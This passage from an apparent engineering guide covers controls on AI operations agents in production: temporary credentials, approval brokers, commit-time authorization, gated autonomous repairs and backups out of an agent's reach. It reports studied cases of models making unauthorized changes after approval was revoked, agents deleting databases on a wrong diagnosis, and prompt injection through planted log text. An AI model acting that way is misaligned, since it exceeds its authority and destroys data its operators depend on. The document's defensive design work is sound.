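2. **Request.** The agent names the incident, resource, action and duration:

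```text
Incident   INC-2291, opened by the monitoring system at 03:00
Resource   Orders database, production account
Action     Raise storage from 500 to 600 GB
Duration   15 minutes
```

3. **Approval.** The on-call engineer decides. If she told the agent to make the request, a colleague decides instead.
4. **Issue.** The broker obtains temporary credentials, narrows them to this database with a session policy and makes the change itself. AWS uses one permission for enlarging a database and for switching off its automatic backups, so the broker also has to fix the contents of the request.
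5. **Expiry.** The broker discards the credentials when the change is complete, and they expire after 15 minutes in any case.
6. **Review.** The next day, an engineer compares the request with AWS's log of what happened.

Unanswered requests should expire quickly too. According to Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, a request for immediate access stays open for 24 hours. A manager reading her email at 9 a.m. could approve a repair for an emergency that ended at 4 a.m. The shop's requests expire after 15 minutes, and the agent then has to submit a new one with current evidence.

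### Borrowing an administrator's rights on Azure

When Azure SRE Agent's own identity lacks permission for a command, the agent can use an administrator's credentials through the on-behalf-of flow instead of getting a temporary role. The administrator sees a "Grant permissions" button, whereas an "Approve action" button means the agent already has the rights it needs. Microsoft applies the same flow to autonomous incident response, so an agent with only Reader rights has to wait for an administrator even at night.

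While it waits, the agent keeps its Reader rights, including those over alerts and monitoring settings. Approval adds no rights to its own identity.

Microsoft gives two accounts of when the agent stops using an administrator's borrowed permissions. According to *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent returns to its own identity after the operation and doesn't retain the permissions. According to the product's site, it can keep using the administrator's token throughout a deep investigation. The accounts may describe different cases, but an administrator should assume the longer period until she has tested how long the access lasts. A temporary role would be safer because an engineer chooses its permissions in advance, so the agent can't borrow everything an administrator holds.

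### Checking the agent's reason

Google Cloud stores the reason for an access request as free text and gives the example "Emergency service for outage". One of Emarsys's examples is "Testing". People often give poor reasons, but a person who invents one may have to defend it to a colleague. A model can write a fluent, specific reason for almost any request, including one based on a misread log or on instructions that an attacker planted in the log, so a convincing reason doesn't show that the agent needs the access.

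Google instead attaches a ticket or case number, which a program can check. Barrett and colleagues describe support staff who look at a customer's payment details and give the number of that customer's case. The program can then confirm that the details and the case belong to the same customer. The shop's broker makes similar checks before it asks anyone for approval:

| Check | What passes | How the check could fail |
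|---|---|---|
| Open incident | A person or the monitoring system opened it, and it names the orders database | The agent can open incidents itself |
| Matching alert | A low-disk alert for that database is active now | The agent can change monitoring settings |
| Runbook step | The written procedure for this alert allows up to 20% more storage | The agent, or an attacker, can edit the procedure |

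The evidence has to come from systems the agent can't change. For instance, Azure SRE Agent's monitoring rights would weaken the alert check. These checks can confirm that the disk is filling up but can't show why, so an engineer still has to find the cause after approving more space.

### Expiry and revocation

A temporary grant may expire before the agent finishes its work. If the agent has 30 minutes of access and needs 40 to copy a table, the copy stops three-quarters of the way through. The broker should not start a step that won't fit in the remaining time, and engineers should divide long jobs into steps that can stop safely. A permissions pipeline can also end a grant early by accident. Google Cloud warns that Terraform may remove temporary roles that aren't in its configuration, depending on how a team has set it up.

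Revoked access may also keep working for a while. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, removing a role typically takes effect in two minutes but can take seven minutes or more. Removing someone from a group can take hours to take effect. The group delay matters for exemptions from an organization-level deny rule, because Google Cloud doesn't support time limits in deny policies and a team may grant the exemption through group membership.

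How long a deleted credential keeps working depends on its type. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports ten trials by Aikido Security, in which deleted API keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes. Keys for service accounts stopped working after about five seconds. A team should measure the delay for the credentials its agent uses.

Temporary access can have effects that last after the credentials expire. With 15 minutes of administrator rights, an agent could create a permanent key or schedule a nightly job that runs under another identity. The shop therefore does not grant the agent the right to create identities, keys or scheduled jobs, and the reviewer still checks for new ones.

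### Checking authority when the change takes effect

An agent may also act on an approval that someone has since withdrawn. For example, an engineer might approve a deployment, then revoke her approval while the agent is preparing it. A service that checks only the program, its version and the target will still install the program, because none of those has changed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the approval in the same indivisible step that makes the change.

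When the service carries out an action, it needs a live approval for that exact action. The facts behind the approval must still be true, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the task must not have been cancelled. All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Otherwise, a service could combine an old but still live approval with current facts from a newer, revoked one, and carry out a change that nobody approved in its current form.

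Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security flaws, across three agent products, in which an approval failed to limit what ran. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewritten script. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in a single product, so the sample doesn't show how common such flaws are.

He also gave five models 18 invented tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, something removed that authority. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorized change:

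| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. In 22 of the 36 planned runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so even a more careful model couldn't have solved the problem. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

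When the service checked authority itself, it blocked every unauthorized change, but this result was guaranteed because the scorer used the same rule. In a test with coding agents, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs with only a version check, even though someone had silently revoked approval. With the full check, they published nothing to production. In 11 runs they then published to staging, which had its own approval and was the fallback in their instructions. The additional check typically took less than a millisecond.

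The approval and the target often sit in separate services. In that case, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation that expires, but the reservation may still work after someone revokes the approval. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but makes more valid requests fail. In a desktop test with 16 simultaneous workers, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, while about 99% of those for separate targets finished within one second.

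The shop can add such a check to its own services but not to AWS, which has no record of the shop's approvals. For changes on AWS, the broker checks the approval and the alert immediately before sending the request. A revocation in the fraction of a second after that check would come too late to stop the change.

### Whether an agent should hold emergency rights

The main argument for giving an agent break-glass access is that no one may respond when called. Google has also been moving production work away from people, and Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* states the company's goal of doing maintenance through automation, safe proxies or audited emergency access. But that automation makes predictable changes through narrow tools, while break-glass access opens a broad interface for problems that nobody predicted. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass access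 often bypasses safety checks.

Diagnoses are also least certain during emergencies, when logs may be late or missing and several systems may fail at once. An attacker who can cause an outage could use it to get the agent to invoke its emergency rights. Requiring the agent to request those rights first adds little protection if every request is approved automatically. Emarsys notes that for ordinary automated accounts that need access at unpredictable times, automatic approval prevents accidental use but doesn't stop someone who has stolen the credentials.

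Suppose the disk holding the shop's orders database fills up at 3 a.m. and every order fails. The agent diagnoses the problem by 3:02, and enlarging the disk takes three minutes. Under one policy, the agent must ask an engineer, who needs ten minutes to wake up and check the request. Under the other, the agent holds the `recovery` role and acts at once.

The agent may mistake the failed writes for a sign that the database is damaged and use the `recovery` role to delete it, intending to restore a snapshot. Deleting the database also deletes its automatic backups, so an engineer needs four hours to restore last night's copy from the backup account. Under the first policy, the agent can't request a deletion, and the engineer finds the full disk herself.

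| Failed orders | Agent must ask | Agent holds `recovery` |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, engineer answers | 1,800 | 600 |
| Right diagnosis, nobody answers until 7 a.m. | 29,200 | 600 |
| Wrong diagnosis, engineer answers | 1,800 | 30,200 |
| Wrong diagnosis, nobody answers until 7 a.m. | 29,200 | 57,600 |

If an engineer answers, emergency rights reduce expected failed orders only if the agent makes this mistake less than about 4% of the time. If nobody answers until morning, the rights reduce failed orders even if the agent makes the mistake almost half the time. Neither figure includes the records of orders placed since the last backup, which the shop would also lose. The shop can't estimate the error rate well, because it has few serious emergencies to test the agent on.

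A second on-call engineer is a better investment than break-glass rights for the agent. If the system calls her when the first engineer hasn't answered after five minutes, the shop loses 2,400 orders, and no agent needs the right to delete the database. A company with nobody available at night has a stronger case for letting the agent act alone, but the agent could handle this failure with a standing permission to enlarge the disk, without break-glass rights.

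### Rehearsing the emergency route

A drill can follow AWS's *Emergency failover process*, in which an administrator turns on a direct login, engineers ask to join the emergency group, and they sign in and choose a role. Every three months, the shop pretends that its normal login has failed and times an engineer as she follows these steps. She uses the `recovery` role to delete a disposable database, and a colleague confirms that the alarm went off and that her name appears in the log. The shop chooses a different engineer each time so that emergency access doesn't depend on one person remembering the steps.

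The drill also tests the agent's requests for access. The agent first submits a request with a closed incident number, which the broker should reject. It then submits a valid request, which the first engineer deliberately ignores to check that the system calls the second engineer. During a longer harmless task, an engineer revokes the agent's grant and measures how long its requests keep succeeding. Finally, the agent tries to assume the `recovery` role, and AWS should refuse.

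## Letting an agent change production during a live incident

While an agent waits for approval during an outage, customers keep getting errors. A team can reasonably let the agent act without waiting for approval if delay would do serious harm, the fault is familiar, the repair is narrow and easy to reverse, and monitoring soon shows whether the repair worked. The shop already lets its agent restart one checkout instance on this basis. Google wants its agents to handle routine faults, such as a local shortage of capacity or a task that fails for a known and temporary reason, so that engineers can work on new and complicated ones.

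The hardest condition to check is whether the fault is familiar, because the agent makes the diagnosis. Sensible designers assume some diagnoses will be wrong and limit the damage a wrong repair can do.

### How AI Operator and Actus divide the work

Google splits the job between two systems. AI Operator, a language-model agent, investigates alerts and chooses repairs, but it can't run the tools that change production. It has to send each repair to Actus, a separate service that checks the request and carries it out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the whole sequence:

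1. An alert arrives, and AI Operator starts several investigations in parallel. It draws on monitoring signals, the service's playbook and examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents.
2. AI Operator settles on a cause and picks a repair from a list that Actus supplies. If it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and gives her the full history of the investigation.
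3. Actus fills in the missing details of the request and turns it into an exact plan.
4. Actus does a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident, looks for other actions already under way and assesses the current risk.
5. If everything passes and the agent has enough autonomy for this action, which AI Operator currently has only in minor incidents, Actus carries it out. If the risk is high or production is in an unusual state, Actus downgrades the request and asks an engineer to approve it.
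6. Actus monitors the change until it succeeds or fails. AI Operator then waits for a set period, and if the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and looks for a different repair.

The check for other actions catches repairs that look safe when approved separately but could together stop a service. Before moving traffic away from a group of servers, Google's service also confirms that the remaining machines have enough capacity, and it limits how many of these moves can happen at once. Engineers can pause all the agents' actions at any time.

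None of these checks verifies the diagnosis. If AI Operator mistakes a healthy group of servers for the cause, and the other groups have room for its traffic, Actus will move the traffic anyway. The move should do little harm, but the outage will continue until the agent or an engineer finds the real cause.

### What Google has measured

Google publishes two figures for how much AI shortens incidents, and both are for systems that assist engineers. The first is for a system that suggests a likely cause to the on-call engineer, along with steps to verify it. The average time to mitigate an incident, or stop its effects on users, was 10% shorter with the suggestion than without it.

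In the second case, software builds a dashboard for the incident from more than a hundred automated checks written by Google's product teams. Mitigation time fell by about 44%, but only for incidents the dashboards support, and those may be easier than the rest. If the shop normally took 30 minutes to mitigate an outage, a 10% cut would save 3 minutes and a 44% cut would save about 13. The shop couldn't add the two savings together, because both tools shorten the same search for a cause.

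The figures don't cover repairs that an agent makes alone. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google doesn't publish a failure rate for the agent's autonomous actions or the number of requests that Actus downgraded. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one incident that AI Operator misdiagnosed and failed to fix. A second model reviewed the failure and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. The paper is useful as a design, but other companies can't use it to estimate how often such an agent would make an outage worse.

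### AWS's approvals and Azure's autonomous mode

AWS originally advised customers to give DevOps Agent only read permissions. In July 2026, AWS began showing proposed repairs in the same view as the investigation, where an engineer can edit them before applying them. A person must still approve each change, so during an overnight incident a team would save time on diagnosis but have to wait for an engineer to wake up and approve the repair.

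That may change with the agent's successor, AWS Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), an automated news alert, reports that the new agent became generally available in December and can help resolve problems. The alert doesn't mention whether the agent can act without approval, so a team should find out before upgrading.

Azure SRE Agent can already act alone in Autonomous mode. In an example from Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a production server triggers a memory alert at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%, that nobody has deployed anything recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the server immediately, without the approval it would need in Review mode. After memory use falls to 42%, it reports the incident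 as resolved.

The restart probably hasn't removed the cause. If memory use climbs again at the same rate, the server will be back at 94% around 6 a.m. Restarting was still a good first response, because it gave the team more than two hours to look for the leak. But in Autonomous mode the team might not start looking, because the agent has closed the incident. The shop should have its agent leave the incident open and notify an engineer if the same alert returns within a day.

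Microsoft's agent won't run delete or remove commands, or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. It also doesn't bypass locks that administrators place on important resources. Otherwise it can run any Azure command that its identity has permission for. For example, it can stop a web app, which takes the app offline just as deleting it would. Microsoft's examples of commands the agent can run include one that grants permissions to other identities. The identity's permissions are therefore the main limit in Autonomous mode, and Microsoft suggests starting with permissions for a single resource.

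### Undoing and restricting repairs

Researchers have tested several ways to limit the harm of a bad repair. STRATUS, a system that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, has a safety property called transactional no-regression, which *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research, compares to a rollback mechanism. In a database, a transaction either completes or leaves nothing changed. A repair system based on this idea would undo a change that made things worse before the agent tried another. If the shop's agent shortened a timeout and errors rose, the old timeout would be restored before the next repair, so failed repairs couldn't accumulate.

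An undo mechanism needs a reliable way to tell whether a change made things worse, and it can't recover orders that failed before it reversed the change. According to the review, the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. Its system divides the work among four agents. The Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands, and the Executor runs commands that make changes, but only if they are on an approved list. Before acting, the Executor can ask the Probe to check the target one last time. The Compressor condenses the commands' output, and the Observer sees only this summary.

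AOI solved 66.3% of 86 tasks on AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. However, AOI had five attempts at each task and needed only one success, whereas in a live incident a failed first attempt may already have done damage. On 63 of the tasks, a small model that a company could run on its own machines solved 33.7% per attempt before training and 42.9% after. Yang and colleagues credit AOI's higher score to separating reading from writing, but their system also handles memory and long outputs differently, so the separation may account for only part of the gain.

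*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) restricts the agent more tightly. Its planner can write repairs only in a small language with seven basic operations. A small program outside the model checks each repair's target, its type of operation and any conflicts. If the program rejects a repair, it returns the broken rule to the planner, which gets up to three attempts. The planner may still choose the wrong operation, but only from a set that engineers considered in advance.

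### Simulating a repair first

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, which simulates each repair before it reaches production. A model proposes a ranked list of repairs, limited to five kinds: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting requests and restoring an earlier configuration. The simulator replays the last five minutes of measurements and predicts each repair's effects over the next minute.

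GuardedAct then estimates the blast radius, *B*. It looks at every service within three steps of the target and counts how much of the simulated minute each one spends with much slower responses or many more errors. Busy services count for more. The final score combines *B* with *r*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how easily an action of that kind can be undone:

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

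*B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a test application with 30 running components and ran each scenario 100 times:

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
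|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | None |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | None |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | None |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35% |

More than half the reduction in harm came from the short list of actions, which requires neither a simulator nor an engineer's time. The simulation added about eight seconds per action. The average recovery time of 61 seconds leaves almost no time for a person to wake up and read a request, so a real team that had to answer 35% of requests would probably recover much more slowly.

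The scoring formula has two weaknesses that a team should fix before copying it. Restoring a configuration has an *r* of 0.90, so its score can't fall below 0.9 and GuardedAct never requires a person's approval, even if the old configuration would break every service. For a restart, *r* is 0.10, and the score depends on what else the model proposes. A restart with a blast radius of 0.3 scores 0.10 and needs a person's approval if it is the only proposal. If the model also proposes a repair with a blast radius of 1.0, the same restart scores 0.73 and runs automatically. A fixed limit on the blast radius would avoid both problems.

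Raising the required score from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. Removing the gate altogether also reduced recovery, by 14 to 20 points. It is hard to see why, since recovery was best with a very lenient gate. Cai and colleagues warn that a repair targeting the wrong service can look safe in the simulation and still run.

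### Deciding whether to act at all

Dai and colleagues, who set separate limits on blast radius and reversibility, also let their program escalate an incident to a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. Many incidents clear up without help, and a needless restart can cause a new one. The program learns to repair as many incidents as it can while keeping the share of repairs that fail or make matters worse below a target.

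In the tests, the rate of such bad repairs was 11.2% for the program, 18.3% for a fixed runbook and 21.4% for a language model without a safety check. The program also resolved slightly more incidents than the runbook, 78.6% against 76.1%, although this count includes incidents that a person resolved after an escalation.

The program missed its 10% target for bad repairs. With a stricter target of 5%, its bad-repair rate was 7.8%, and it escalated almost half its decisions. A team using such a program would have to measure the actual rate rather than treat the target as a guarantee. The program also learned from simulated operators who made a quarter of their choices at random, and training it on real incident records might produce different results.

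The program escalated 27.8% of decisions when the on-call engineer was moderately busy but only 2.8% when she was very busy. Dai and colleagues consider this a benefit because it saves her attention for the least clear cases. But it could be dangerous, because engineers are busiest during large outages, when diagnoses are least reliable. The program's risk limits still apply then, but a team that wants more protection could have the agent wait or call a second engineer.

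### Autonomous repair in Azure's network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) makes the strongest claims about production. Malik works on Microsoft Azure's network, where one agent classifies an incident, another plans a repair, a third carries it out and a fourth verifies the result. If the verification fails, the system restores the previous state. Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without a person, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved a needless repair, and none of those repairs affected customers.

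These results are encouraging, but Malik doesn't give the number of incidents, the share that count as well understood, or the length of the trial beyond "multiple months", and says only that automatic rollbacks happened in "a small percentage" of attempts. The 5% figure covers only repairs made when nothing was wrong, not wrong repairs to real faults. The number of incidents matters most for judging the safety record. If the system made 60 needless repairs and none affected customers, the true rate of harm could still be almost 5%, whereas with 3,000 it would probably be below 0.1%.

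The system also adjusts an agent's autonomy separately for each category of incident. An agent gains autonomy after it consistently meets set thresholds for success, speed, needless repairs, rollbacks and overrides by engineers, and loses it if failures rise. Another company could copy this structure but would have to choose its own thresholds, because Malik doesn't publish them.

### Calculating the value of waiting at the shop

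The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an outage stops every order and costs the shop $1,000 a minute. The on-call engineer takes 8 minutes to open, check and approve the agent's request, so waiting costs $8,000. The agent's repairs are wrong 5% of the time, and the engineer would catch 60% of the wrong ones. *H* is the harm a wrong repair does.

| What happens | Chance | Acting at once, compared with waiting |
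|---|---|---|
| The repair is right | 95% | Saves $8,000 |
| The repair is wrong, and the engineer would have caught it | 3% | Costs *H* |
| The repair is wrong, and the engineer would have missed it | 2% | About the same |

The expected gain from acting at once is therefore:

0.95 × $8,000 − 0.05 × 0.6 × *H*

A wrong restart might cost $2,000 (*H*), because it interrupts a few orders on one instance. Restarting at once gains about $7,540 on average, and would still gain $3,400 if half of the agent's restarts were wrong.

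The result is different for a database failover, in which the shop stops using its main orders database and switches to a standby copy. If the main database was healthy and keeps running, both databases may accept orders, and the shop might have to close for eight hours while engineers reconcile the two. With *H* at $500,000, acting at once loses about $7,400 on average. The shop should wait for approval whenever a wrong repair would cost more than about $253,000.

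The result also depends on how carefully the engineer reads. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's engineer did no better, an automatic failover would come out $4,200 ahead under the formula, even though the agent's mistakes would still cost an average of $25,000 per failover. It would come out ahead only because the engineer's review would catch so few mistakes, so the shop should improve the review or have an engineer diagnose database faults herself.

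If a single $500,000 loss would bankrupt a small company, the company should require approval for the failover even when the formula shows a gain on average.

### How much evidence promotion requires

Whether the agent should start the failover at once depends on its error rate, which is 5% here. At 1%, acting at once would gain $4,920 on average. The shop needs a record of the agent's repairs before relying on a rate that low. A short run of successes proves little, because an agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of getting through 30 repairs without a failure.

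The usual calculation asks which failure rates would make an unbroken run of successes unlikely. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 cases without a failure put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence:

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
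| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. The shop would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If all 300 restarts dealt with the same memory leak, they show little more than that the agent can recognize that leak. A new model, a different set of tools or a redesigned checkout service can change the failure rate, so the shop should repeat at least part of the test after any of these changes. It must also count the repairs engineers rejected. If the agent proposed 320 repairs and engineers rejected 20 bad ones, the other 300 might all succeed, but without the review the agent would have made those 20 bad repairs too.

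Google gathers much of its evidence about how well agents handle incidents without letting them change anything. Every night, it tests its agents on recent real incidents and compares their proposed repairs with what engineers did. A proposal counts as correct only if it matches exactly, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone doesn't count. The best comparison data comes from engineers, who confirm or correct a suggested description of their repair when an incident ends. An agent has to do well against this verified data for a sustained period before Google lets it act alone on a particular kind of incident.

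This method can also fail because a tired engineer may accept the suggested description without reading it, and any error in it then becomes part of the standard. Matching the engineer's choice doesn't prove the repair worked, since she may have been wrong or the fault may have cleared up on its own. The team could use past incidents to rule out bad agents, then count supervised repairs in production before removing the approval requirement.

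If the agent proposes ten restarts a day, the shop can collect 300 cases in a month. Failovers are too rare to build a record that quickly. An automatic failover would do more good than harm on average if the agent's error rate were below about 2.6%, and the shop would need 114 consecutive successes to show that it was. At two failovers a year, that would take 57 years. Rehearsals in staging would add cases, but the engineers would be creating the faults, and real ones may be harder to diagnose.

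The shop could make a wrong failover less harmful much more quickly, by changing the procedure so that the main database always stops accepting orders before the standby starts. If that reduced the harm to $100,000, acting at once would gain $4,600 on average, even with an agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

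## Making agent mistakes recoverable

Some harmful actions will get past every permission and approval gate. The damage then depends on how much data the team can restore and how long that takes. The team can protect its data in several ways, but most of these protections can each be defeated by a single request. The team should identify that request for each protection and deny it to every identity the agent could reach.

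### Protections inside the production account

Deletion protection, the weakest of these, is a setting that makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a resource. On RDS, which runs the shop's orders database, it is on by default for databases created in the web console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. It stops a delete command aimed at the wrong database. But one `modify-db-instance` request turns it off without an outage, and an agent whose delete command was just refused may well try that next. The shop's account-wide deny rule is stronger because nobody can remove it from inside the account.

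The caller can also use the delete request to skip the final snapshot and discard the automated backups in the database's region. Manual snapshots survive, as do automated backups already copied to another region. AWS may be able to recover the database for up to six days after deletion, but it doesn't promise to.

Soft deletion makes data unavailable immediately but destroys it only after a delay. Google's *Data Integrity* gives common delays of 15 to 60 days, because people notice most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days. Railway's delay is 48 hours, so if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the data is destroyed at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns on Monday.

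Soft deletion protects data only if every delete request goes through the delay. Google's worst sudden data losses came from developers who didn't know the existing code and wrote new deletion jobs, often for large batches of data. Google therefore recommends building the delay into the storage system, where new code can't easily avoid it. The same risk applies to coding agents, which often write deletion code without knowing the existing code.

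Versioning keeps earlier states of a file or record, so overwriting it doesn't destroy the old contents. Google found this useful against corruption but not against most accidental deletions, because some systems remove an item's history when someone deletes the item. An engineer can check whether a system does this by deleting a test file and trying to recover it.

Some databases now offer versioning for whole tables. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database in which an agent can create a branch, change it, compare it with the original and merge the result. The work required depends on the size of the change, not the size of the database. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Most of those rollbacks were part of trying out alternatives,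 so they don't show that agents make 50 times as many mistakes.

Point-in-time recovery combines a full copy of the database with a log of every later change. To undo a bad migration, an engineer restores the copy and replays the log up to the moment before the migration. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a recovery window of about four weeks for PostgreSQL and seven days for MySQL, with the newest restorable moment about a minute old. Railway restores into a new database, so the engineer can copy back only the rows she needs.

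Turning off point-in-time recovery can destroy the log archive. For a single Railway database, the change that disables the feature also deletes the archive unless someone removes that step before deploying. Setting backup retention to zero on RDS has a similar effect. The restored Railway database also holds a credential that can write to the original's archive, so an agent sent to inspect the restored copy could damage the archive.

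A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. On RDS, a manual snapshot remains after its database is deleted, but one `delete-db-snapshot` request removes the snapshot. On Railway, wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

### Copies the agent can't reach

The shop keeps its most important copies in the backup account, where neither the engineers' everyday logins nor the agent has any permissions. The production backup job may add copies there but can't change or delete them. An agent in production could still stop the job, so the backup account raises an alarm if a new copy doesn't arrive on time.

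The shop also makes these copies immutable, meaning nobody can change or delete them before a set date. AWS offers two kinds of lock for a backup vault, the container that holds the copies. In governance mode, anyone with the `DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration` permission can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user and AWS, can remove it after a grace period of at least three days.

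AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and then deletes the contents of its backup vault, even if the vault has a compliance lock. The shop therefore has to restrict who can close the backup account as carefully as it protects the copies. It also keeps the backups' encryption keys in that account.

Someone with the right permission can still share a locked disk snapshot with another account, so the lock doesn't keep the data secret. A mistake in the lock's settings can also be permanent, because a copy with its retention set to "Always" stays in the vault forever and the shop keeps paying to store it. The shop should try the lock on an empty vault first and set a maximum retention period that fits its duty to erase customers' data.

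### What Railway changed after PocketOS

In August 2025, Railway announced a way to recover deleted volumes (Railway, 2025), but its older API route still deleted them immediately. Another customer lost a volume through that route on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the API's documentation warned.

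Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through the website now also applied to those deleted through the API. In Railway's statement on the incident, Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting a volume's backups, and promises to make each token's level of access clearer. Two weeks later, Railway's *Changelog #0290* (2026) introduced point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL as a beta feature.

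These changes would have made PocketOS's recovery much faster, but they leave some gaps. Railway's current documentation page, *Backups*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Wiping may be a different operation from deleting the volume, or the page may be out of date. A customer can find out by testing on a disposable volume.

The delay doesn't apply to commands run inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who lost tables this way complained that Railway's statement arguably implied more protection than the company provides. Point-in-time recovery can restore data lost this way, but only if someone turned it on beforehand.

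Deleting a project can remove everything in it, including storage. After the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer called document8n considered keeping backups in a bucket inside the same project (*What are best practices for backing up the production data?*). A reply written on Railway's behalf warned that this is "not a real backup if something takes the whole project down" and recommended keeping a copy elsewhere.

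### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the moment to which a team can restore its data, and everything newer is lost. The recovery time is how long the restoration takes. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* advises making backups often enough to keep data loss within the limit the business can accept, so a limit of 15 minutes requires a backup at least every 15 minutes. Replit (2026) added scheduled backups in September that create one restore point a day, so a team relying on them can still lose a full day's data.

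The shop takes 120 orders a minute, so the interval between backups makes a large difference. The table is based on four assumptions: the deletion happens just before the next backup, restoring takes four hours, a program can rebuild 95% of the missing orders from other records, and a person needs five minutes for each of the rest.

| Backup interval | Order records lost | New orders that fail during the restore | Manual work to rebuild records |
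|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 172,800 | 28,800 | 720 hours |
| One hour | 7,200 | 28,800 | 30 hours |
| Five minutes | 600 | 28,800 | 2.5 hours |

On average, a deletion happens halfway between two backups and loses half the records added in that interval. With hourly or more frequent backups, the shop loses more orders during the restore than from the database, so it should speed up restores before backing up more often. Google notes that restoring probably takes as long as making the backup. Copying a whole file system can take hours, while a database-level copy might take 40 minutes.

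The missing orders are a problem because the payment provider has already charged those customers. Before the restored database goes live, an engineer stops every scheduled job that charges cards, ships goods or sends emails. Orders paid for since the backup still look unpaid in the restored database, so these jobs could charge customers twice.

The engineer then downloads every charge and refund since the recovery point and matches them to orders. If a charge has no matching order, she needs to recreate the order, which she can do from the confirmation email and the warehouse's records. If those don't show what the customer bought, the shop has to ask the customer or return the money.

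### Slow corruption

Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved small errors or deletions that nobody discovered for weeks or months. Replicas don't help, because they copy mistaken deletions along with every other change.

Suppose the shop's agent writes a clean-up job that passes review but mistakes some of last year's orders for test data and deletes 200 of them every night. Someone notices after 40 nights, when 8,000 orders are missing. The shop keeps its snapshots for 35 days, so the oldest one lacks the 1,000 orders deleted on the first five nights. Engineers can copy the other 7,000 back from that snapshot, but restoring the whole snapshot would discard about six million newer orders. If the shop had also kept monthly snapshots for a year, engineers could have recovered the remaining 1,000.

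Early detection limits the damage. Gmail runs programs called data validators that look for inconsistencies in stored data, and its developers count on finding the bugs that cause them within 24 hours. Google advises checking only for errors that would be disastrous to users, since engineers abandon validators that raise too many false alarms. The shop could check every night that each past charge still has an order and that the number of last year's orders hasn't fallen. The check should run under its own identity so that the agent can't change it.

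### Effects no backup reverses

A backup restores only a shop's own data. If its AI agent tells 5,000 customers that their orders are cancelled, restoring the database doesn't remove the emails from their inboxes, and some customers will already have bought elsewhere. If the agent pays refunds by mistake, the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it. After a leak, the shop can replace a password, but it can't make a customer's address secret again.

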